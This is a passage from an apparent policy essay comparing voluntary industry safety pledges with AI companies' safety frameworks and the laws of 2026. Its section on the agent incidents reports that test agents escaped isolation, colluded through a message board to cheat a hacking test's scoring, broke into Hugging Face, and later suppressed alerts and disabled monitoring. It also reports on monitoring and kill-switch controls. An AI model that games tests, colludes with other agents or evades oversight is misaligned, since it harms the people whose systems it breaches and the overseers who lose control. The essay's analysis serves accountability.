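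OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule from the start, and the rule makes sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm by itself. But OpenAI could have amended the framework before it needed the narrower reading. Instead, it explained that reading in the document that accompanied the release, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand which safeguards to expect.

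The framework that xAI published in August 2025 has the opposite weakness, a threshold that is precise but undemanding. It uses MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. A model is acceptable for release only if it is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases. Outsiders can check the score against the threshold, but a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass, so a pass is weak evidence of honesty.

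### The laws

Karnofsky hoped that regulators would copy what companies were already doing, and to some extent they did. Anthropic says its policy helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. But Karnofsky also says that regulators find it much easier to require existing practices than new ones, and that no law has come close to requiring particular safeguards or a pause. Mowshowitz counters that if regulators mostly require existing practices, companies that promise less will get weaker laws.

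California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A company that develops the most powerful models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any significant change. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not make misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. The law also protects employees who report dangers. According to Williams and Freund, companies must also send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, containing much the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the state doesn't require an outside audit.

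New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold. The Paypers, a trade news service, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that these developers must publish frameworks and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to make large developers pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

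The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply in another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

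For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the European maximum is $1.5 billion. The American fines would matter mainly if a court counted many violations, as happened to Meta in New Mexico, or if a finding against a company damaged its reputation.

### Do the laws reward vague frameworks?

Like the law on deception, a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test every model with outside experts before staff use it, and another promises to test models "as appropriate". If both skip the outside tests, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Several platforms responded to the change in Europe's disinformation code by promising less.

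Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange about this between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation. Calvin said that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative to its own policy, and that the compliance document contained no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. In his reply, Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict filtering of biological information, and cited its support for SB 53.

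Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that the voluntary policy can concentrate on its most important measures and not grow to cover every legal duty. A company could reasonably want separate documents, because the law and the policy differ in scope. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while the voluntary policy is about threats on the scale of human survival or the collapse of global systems.

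Even so, the arrangement has the effect that critics predicted. The legal duty to follow a framework applies most directly to Anthropic's compliance document, while the more ambitious goals are in a separate document that the company can rewrite, as it did five times in 2026. This is a single case, and nobody can show that Anthropic would have made its promises legally binding under a different law. But OpenAI's dispute is also consistent with the critics' prediction. OpenAI was accused under SB 53 because its framework contained a specific requirement, and the simplest way to avoid another accusation would be to make that requirement less specific.

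Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting minimum safeguards, so that a company gains nothing by promising less. The European code goes further toward this than the state laws, because it specifies what a framework must cover and the AI Office can question whether a company's measures are adequate. Illinois's audits will help less if, like those under the White House Accord, they only check whether a company follows its own standards.

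## How AI companies responded to the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents did this without being told to, in an attempt to cheat on OpenAI's test of their hacking ability. OpenAI admitted its part quickly, whereas tobacco companies and Facebook had denied or played down problems until outsiders exposed them. But several of OpenAI's corrections turned out to be incomplete, as theirs had been.

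### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

The story came out in stages over six weeks.

| Date | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also used a few accounts on other companies' services |
| August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | The agents had cooperated through message boards |
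| 26 August | OpenAI | Some of its staff had seen warning signs in late May |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 700 agents had joined the attack |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Facebook, by comparison, knew for more than two years that a developer had passed on its users' data before the public found out. But Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its part for long.

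In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruding agents before OpenAI realised they were its own.

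OpenAI said in its first statement, published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), that it had switched off some safeguards on purpose. That was reasonable, because a test of hacking skill is of little use if the model refuses to hack. But that reason does not explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the test. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

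OpenAI promised a full technical report but published it only after considerable pressure. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack two days after the first disclosure, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In August, 31 members of Congress asked for internal logs. OpenAI replied on 2 September without handing them over, which Representative Greg Casar called "deeply concerning", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*.

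### An outside investigation with agreed limits

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate why the agents had behaved as they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. They took no payment and wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

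They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used a shared message board to help one another cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could fool it. Some agents refused to take part, according to OpenAI's own report.

Greenblatt (2026) acknowledges that, under the agreement with OpenAI, the researchers did not examine how good the company's safeguards were, how far the security breach went, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July, so they did not study the warning signs in May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

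This was still a better check than PricewaterhouseCoopers's review of Facebook's privacy programme, because the researchers were unpaid, published what they found and could read the raw record. Their findings are good evidence about the agents' behaviour but not about whether OpenAI had been careless, because the company had agreed to answer a different question.

METR had already called for a more regular system in which companies would log incidents like this one and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

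### The dispute over the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of danger, High and Critical. It requires safeguards for a Critical model while the model is still in development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards.

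Several critics thought the July attack met that description. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like" the model had met the criteria (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*). Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that on a plain reading it had, but pointed out that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws the agents used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models had reached Critical.

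On 7 August OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might have reached the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. Neither that post nor OpenAI's summary of the July incident, published eight days later, includes a rating for the model that led the attack, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI thought the attack fell short of Critical or chose not to say.

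Johnson also revived his group's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had responded that the model could not work alone for long periods, but it could no longer use that defence because the agents in July had worked for days. OpenAI could still argue that the safeguards against misalignment cover its staff's everyday use of a model, not tests of the model. The wording allows this reading, and only OpenAI can interpret the framework authoritatively.

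### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks, on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company now required monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools in training or tests. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. After a severe alert, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

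OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model was by then the most demanding of its kind that any company had had to act on, since Anthropic had in February dropped its own general promise to pause. OpenAI kept it in part, leaving many Astra workloads paused while others continued under the strictest controls. The promise allowed work to resume once OpenAI had specified safeguards that it judged adequate. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

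On 20 September, a month later, an agent in training reached the internet again and used it to question another company's chatbot. OpenAI said it had wrongly assumed this could not happen in its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe. The monitoring raised an alert, but the training run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. In August, OpenAI had allowed itself 30 minutes.

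OpenAI's correction was partial and still under way. The August measures had reduced the connections to the internet but kept some for routine purposes. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI then set its own agents to look for weaknesses, they found some in almost every remaining service. But OpenAI disclosed the September incident within about a week, far sooner than it had disclosed the warning signs from May. It also stopped all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October.

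Around the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that in tests the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without users' permission. This is the best evidence that the company had become more willing to lose money for safety, but it is not conclusive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal decision not to ship a model that would not have been good for users, and a company with no interest in safety might also have held back an unreliable product.

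### The rules OpenAI adopted in November

In November OpenAI introduced a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). The system addresses one of the two failures in September, because staff no longer depend on each research job to shut itself down. When a person has to decide whether to stop a model, the 35 seconds start only after that decision.

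OpenAI described its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). Its most advanced models now train without live internet access. Each model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI monitors the models in most settings and keeps testing whether its strongest ones can escape. Relying on isolation alone was the main technical mistake in July, and OpenAI no longer does so.

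These changes go well beyond the fault that the July attack exposed, but they leave the decisions with the company. OpenAI writes the safety cases, and its determinations "may be reviewed" by an internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Nobody outside the company can reject a safety case. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had called rigorous safety cases "an aspirational north star". The competition that encouraged OpenAI to restart its tests in July also remains.

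OpenAI's rules for reporting incidents have a similar limit. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI published six new incident reports on 16 September and promised more. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, but it set no deadline for complex ones. An attack like the one in July would be complex, so the most serious incidents have no deadline.

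### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* indicates that three companies were affected. Meta also reported that an advanced model had reached real organisations during a test.

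The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that these companies and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, disclosed their incidents months after they happened. OpenAI was also late in disclosing some of its own, including one from October 2025 that it published in September 2026. The companies may not have recognised earlier incidents for what they were until July, when they had a reason to search their records. But before then, none had a public rule on when it would report such incidents, and one company's admission seems to have prompted the others.

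Anthropic drew a different conclusion from OpenAI about slowing down. In August, citing a 186-page risk report, it said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But in November it delayed new models by six weeks.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press covered the dispute that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

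The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders have little evidence about the dismissals, since most of it is inside OpenAI. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and METR sees some of them only because it agrees to protect them. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may weaken outside checks. METR and Redwood relied on conversations with OpenAI's staff in August, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably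 say less. Inspectors from INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, also depend on employees speaking candidly.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges it misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also claims its conduct is a public nuisance, the argument New Mexico used against Meta. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested these allegations.

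Bonta called the July attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing Bonta's investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents. The state says it therefore does not know how many incidents there were.

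OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's claim that other companies have the same problem, but they do not show whether OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards were true.

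OpenAI's best argument against foreseeability is that its agents used previously unknown flaws. The state's best evidence for it is OpenAI's admission that a team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. The complaint also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that publishing such reports helps prosecutors. But the accusation of obstruction gives them a reason to disclose, and California's SB 53 requires them to report serious incidents.

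California attorney general Rob Bonta has unusual power over OpenAI because he can ask a court to enforce some of its security commitments. They are part of a binding agreement he signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and they include an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI accepted them because it needed his approval.

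### From promises to requests for law

While changing their own rules, the companies began asking governments for binding ones. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had also signed it.

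On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was already doing both.

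Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The essay argues that the industry should slow down and sets out a three-part plan. Anthropic promised to carry out the first part on its own, by giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees'. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, added a plan for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training.

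OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would put outside evaluators inside leading companies (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted companies to be required to fix the faults that testers find. OpenAI's support for the bill is a better sign of sincerity than the request to California, because outside evaluators could embarrass the company, whereas a duty to monitor would require what it already does.

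### The proposed standards body

In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

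Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted an AI safety body with federal oversight. Li Jia, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Days after the three companies' plan became public, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which has no penalties.

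The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could help with the Accord, whose signatories otherwise choose auditors by their own criteria. But signatories must hire auditors by 31 December, probably before the body exists. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not set out any powers of enforcement.

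The comparison with FINRA is weak without such powers. American law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members and is supervised by a government agency. A brokerage that loses its membership can't do most of its business, whereas an AI company that left the new body would lose only the right to call itself a member. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so members would also bear costs that some competitors avoid. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group with similar aims, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation.

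### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about OpenAI's request to California. He said extra rules could become a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff, technology and committees.

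Whether he is right depends on the type of cost. Monitoring uses a share of a company's computing power, so small developers spend less on it than large ones. Committees and written policies cost about the same for every company. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year uses 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Rules about monitoring are therefore less likely than rules about paperwork to protect large companies from competition.

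Kimura accepted that the rules might both give OpenAI an advantage and be necessary. The economics of free riding supports this view. A company that has already paid for safeguards gains when a law makes its rivals pay too, whether it bought them out of concern or calculation, so its motive is weak evidence of whether the law is good. OpenAI itself raised the problem of small companies when it opposed California's bill in 2025, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb such costs. The law that passed doesn't require smaller developers to publish a safety framework, and lawmakers could exempt them from any new requirements too.

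## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares thirteen promises on seven features that might explain why companies kept some and broke others. The entries for regulatory threat and cost are rough judgements, because nobody has measured either on a common scale. The White House Accord of September 2026 is too recent to include.

| Promise | Specific target | Named party answerable | Outside verification | Published results | Sanction | Threat of regulation | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
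|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco's Frank Statement | No | No | No | Partly | No | Weak | Very high | Broken |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | No | Each member | No | No | Never used | Yes | Low for accidents, high for pollution | Probably fewer accidents, no extra cut in pollution |
| INPO's nuclear inspections | Yes | Each utility | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Low, because reliability pays | Better-run plants, but missed Davis-Besse |
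| European car emissions | Yes | No | Yes | Industry average | No | Vague | High | Missed |
| American automatic braking | Yes | Each carmaker | Little | Yes | No | Weak | Low | Kept by all 20 |
| British salt targets | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Low | Less salt in many foods |
| British sugar targets for food | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Weak | High for some foods | Missed |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Each brand | Yes | Partly | Yes | Weak | High for factories | Most hazards repaired, late |
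| Facebook's privacy promises | Partly | Facebook | Paid by Facebook | No | From 2011 | Weak | High | Repeatedly broken |
| 2023 White House AI commitments | No | Each company | No | Partly | No | Some | Mostly low | Average score of 53% |
| Seoul promise to publish AI frameworks | Yes | Each company | Anyone could look | Yes | No | Some | Low | At least 10 of 16 on time |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Yes | Anthropic | No | Partly | No | Weak | Very high | Withdrawn |
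| OpenAI's promise to halt a Critical model | Disputed wording | OpenAI | No | Partly | Small fines | Yes | High | Kept in part |

No single feature in the table predicts the outcome, and thirteen promises are too few to show by counting which features matter. Seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways, and some of them, such as a specific target and published results, usually appear together. The cases that don't fit an explanation are more informative than the counts.

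### Sanctions and cost

The economics of free riding implies that companies will break a costly joint promise unless breaking it costs them more. The tobacco companies faced no penalty and broke theirs. Clothing brands that could lose an arbitration case, and factories that could lose their customers, made most of the required repairs.

The braking pledge fits this pattern badly, because all twenty carmakers kept it although nobody could fine or expel them for breaking it. But keeping it cost little, and a company would have gained little by breaking it. Mercedes-Benz had already fitted the system to 96% of its vehicles in 2017, five years before the deadline, and safety ratings rewarded the companies that followed.

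Facebook broke its promises despite facing a sanction, but the $5 billion fine came almost eight years after the 2011 order that made it possible. Spread over those years, the fine came to about $650 million a year, or just over 1% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. A Bangladeshi factory that refused to make repairs could lose orders from every Accord member at once, though the inspectors used that power sparingly.

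Cost explains more of the differences between the cases in the table than any other feature. Responsible Care comes close to a controlled test, because the same companies pursued two goals under the same lax oversight. They probably did better at preventing accidents, which cost them money, than at reducing pollution, which mostly harmed other people, though the evidence on accidents is uncertain.

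Companies do not always act voluntarily, even when acting would cost them little. Most British makers of fizzy drinks waited for the tax before cutting sugar, although low-sugar drinks were already easy to make. Companies also sometimes keep part of an expensive promise, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it stopped some of its training. By then members of Congress were demanding its internal logs, so the company also had reason to fear the consequences of continuing.

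This reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to call a promise cheap after companies have kept it. The Mercedes-Benz figure avoids this problem because it dates from well before the deadline. Most of the other promises have no comparable early figure.

### Verification, targets and threats

INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, had every feature in the table except published results, yet its inspectors missed the corrosion that left a cavity in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. Publishing INPO's grades would not have helped, because the inspectors did not know about the cavity. Inspectors will overlook some things, however strong their powers, but one failure among about a hundred reactors doesn't make inspection useless.

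Outside checking also did little to make companies keep promises they had strong reasons to break. Officials tracked the emissions of European cars and the sugar in British food, and both industries missed their targets. When independent certifiers began checking American chemical companies, researchers found no discernible effect on accidents or emissions. The carmakers in the braking pledge, by contrast, certified their own systems and kept their promise.

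Researchers who pool many studies give outside checking more credit. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), companies outside the programmes did 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than participants in programmes that let members monitor themselves. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues analysed 103 studies of 23 programmes in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) and found that participants performed better environmentally where a programme had stricter internal rules.

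Self-selection could produce both results. A company with something to hide will prefer a programme without inspections, and one that expects to pass can join a strict programme with little risk. What the inspector examines also matters. PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy procedures and the chemical certifiers assessed management systems, whereas the Accord's engineers inspected columns and exits and could demand repairs.

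The two car pledges suggest that a number and a deadline work better when each company is responsible for its own share. However, the European promise was also much more expensive to keep, so either difference could explain the results. British food companies cut salt even though the Food Standards Agency (FSA) set targets for types of food, not for each company. Anthropic's promise to pause had specific thresholds and applied to one named company, but Anthropic withdrew it before any model had triggered it. Breaking a precise promise is easy to notice, which gives a company a reason to rewrite the promise before breaking it.

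The threat of regulation seems to have worked on British makers of milk drinks, who cut sugar by almost 30% after the government warned that it might tax them. European carmakers also expected a law if they failed, and still missed their target. They may have judged that the law would be slow or mild. Another possibility, from Lyon and Maxwell's model, is that an industry facing a moderate threat does better to volunteer nothing and risk regulation. A threat can also weaken once it has produced a promise. The FSA's warnings about compulsory salt limits lost much of their force after 2010, when ministers who preferred voluntary pledges took over, and some companies then missed the 2012 targets.

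### Three surveys of voluntary programmes

Thirteen promises can't show how often voluntary schemes fail in general. The largest attempt to find out is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. The RSPB searched the web for schemes and found enough information to assess 161, most of them in Europe. It scored each scheme on whether it met its targets, how ambitious those targets were, and how many of the relevant companies joined.

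A scheme needs all three to make much difference. In the researchers' example, half of an industry joins a scheme to cut pollution by 20%, and four fifths of the members meet that target. The industry's pollution then falls by only 8%.

The researchers gave 82% of the schemes a low score on at least one of the three measures. Of the schemes they could assess on each measure, 64% scored low on meeting targets, 78% on ambition and 57% on participation. Among schemes under outside pressure, meaning related regulations, financial incentives or a credible threat of regulation, 34% had no low score on any measure the researchers could assess, compared with 8% of the others.

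That gap is the best evidence in the surveys that threats and incentives matter, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers had information about outside pressure for only 39% of the schemes, and they grouped schemes without such pressure with schemes they had no information on. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well the schemes were documented. The RSPB calls the result indicative only.

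Morgenstern and Pizer studied fewer programmes in more depth for their book *Reality Check* (2007). They collected case studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, and looked for effects beyond what would have happened anyway. Their summary in Resources, *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work*, reports effects ranging from nothing to 28%. The highest figure was for the 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, though they acknowledge that a later study found the opposite. The energy and climate programmes typically achieved about 5%, and none reached 10%.

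Incentives made little difference to the size of these effects. Denmark refunded nearly all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement, and those that broke it had to repay the full refund. Even so, studies found savings of only 2% to 8%. Climate Wise, an American programme that offered companies technical help, had little or no effect on fuel use.

Incentives mattered more for participation. Britain combined its climate agreements with an energy tax, and the agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all those eligible. A programme that cuts its members' energy use by 5% cuts the whole industry's use by 1% if members account for a fifth of it, and by 5% if everyone joins. Morgenstern and Pizer concluded that it was hard to argue for voluntary programmes where governments clearly wanted major changes in behaviour.

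*Voluntary approaches for environmental policy* (2003), by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined new case studies with an extensive search of published research. It concluded that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches was "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". According to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, one reason for the inefficiency is that these schemes seldom direct emissions cuts to the companies that can make them most cheaply.

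The IPCC also describes a more successful case, in which researchers credited between a quarter and a half of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing to a set of agreements and the policies that supported them. Those agreements were legally binding once an industry signed, as the Bangladesh Accord was for clothing brands.

### What the surveys may hide

All three surveys cover programmes that people thought worth writing about. A web search will find little about a scheme that a trade association launched and quietly abandoned. The United States alone had more than 50 federal voluntary programmes by 2004, according to *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2004). The 103 studies that Flankova and colleagues combined covered only 23 programmes, so researchers must have studied some of them repeatedly.

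This bias probably makes voluntary schemes look better than they are. The RSPB's researchers found that schemes with enough information to assess on two or more measures scored higher on average than those they could assess on only one. They suggest that more successful schemes may attract more detailed reviews. The researchers could seldom tell whether a scheme had caused the changes they recorded, and some of their information came from the industries.

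The RSPB's scoring rules could distort the results in either direction. A scheme counted as performing poorly if it failed on any one measure, however well it did on the others. But the researchers treated a target as met if the outcome came within 10% of it. New European cars averaged 153.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2008, 9.6% above the 140-gram target. On one reading of the rule, the carmakers would have met their target despite making only 71% of the promised cut.

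*Reality Check* has a narrower sample than its conclusions suggest. Six of the seven programmes dealt with energy or climate, and one of those six was aimed at households. Energy prices already give companies a reason to use less fuel, so a voluntary programme has less left to achieve. The researchers had to judge a German declaration that eventually covered 19 industries by its results in cement, the only industry with enough historical data.

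One way to avoid relying on selected cases is to look at whole economies. Dijkgraaf, de Jong and colleagues (2010) listed agreements between governments and industries in 24 OECD countries from 1978 to 2006 and tested whether the agreements explained changes in energy efficiency, carbon dioxide emissions or renewable energy use, after accounting for taxes, subsidies and standards. They found very little statistical evidence that the agreements worked. National figures can hide a modest effect if agreements cover only a small part of a country's energy use, but the researchers also used data for separate sectors, which reduces this problem.

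The famous cases are a biased sample, because lawsuits, disasters and leaks produce documents. Historians therefore know far more about tobacco and Facebook than about trade associations that solved a problem, or did nothing, without attracting attention. The surveys of ordinary programmes help correct for this, and they suggest that small effects are more common than major fraud or clear success.

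### How exposure led to reform

Bad publicity by itself usually led companies to apologize, form new committees or add new features. Companies made lasting changes when someone outside could use the exposed facts to penalize them.

In tobacco and social media, leaked papers exposed part of what the companies knew, and lawsuits brought out much more. This process is slow. The 1998 tobacco settlement came decades after the companies' scientists began to worry.

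Buyers can act quickly. The first clothing brands signed the Bangladesh Accord within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, but their pressure did not reach workshops that were not on their supplier lists.

Insurers played an important role only in nuclear power, where the utilities' own insurer set premiums partly by INPO's grades. Insurers have a reason to try to prevent accidents, because they have to pay for them. Even so, INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom changed little until the federal regulator shut the plant.

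Laws were the most reliable way to reach companies that had promised nothing. The European Union replaced the carmakers' missed pledge with a binding limit for each manufacturer, and Britain's drinks tax applied to companies whether or not they had announced plans to cut sugar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives older examples of laws that followed disasters, including the United States' requirement that medicines be approved before sale, which came only after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

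In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders supported the 1926 American law that made some certification compulsory, because they believed that aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The government raised those standards substantially after later accidents, including a 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon. AI companies that now ask for legislation may have a similar motive. Aviation's history suggests that an industry can sincerely want rules and still need stricter ones than it first asked for.

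### How far the comparison carries to AI

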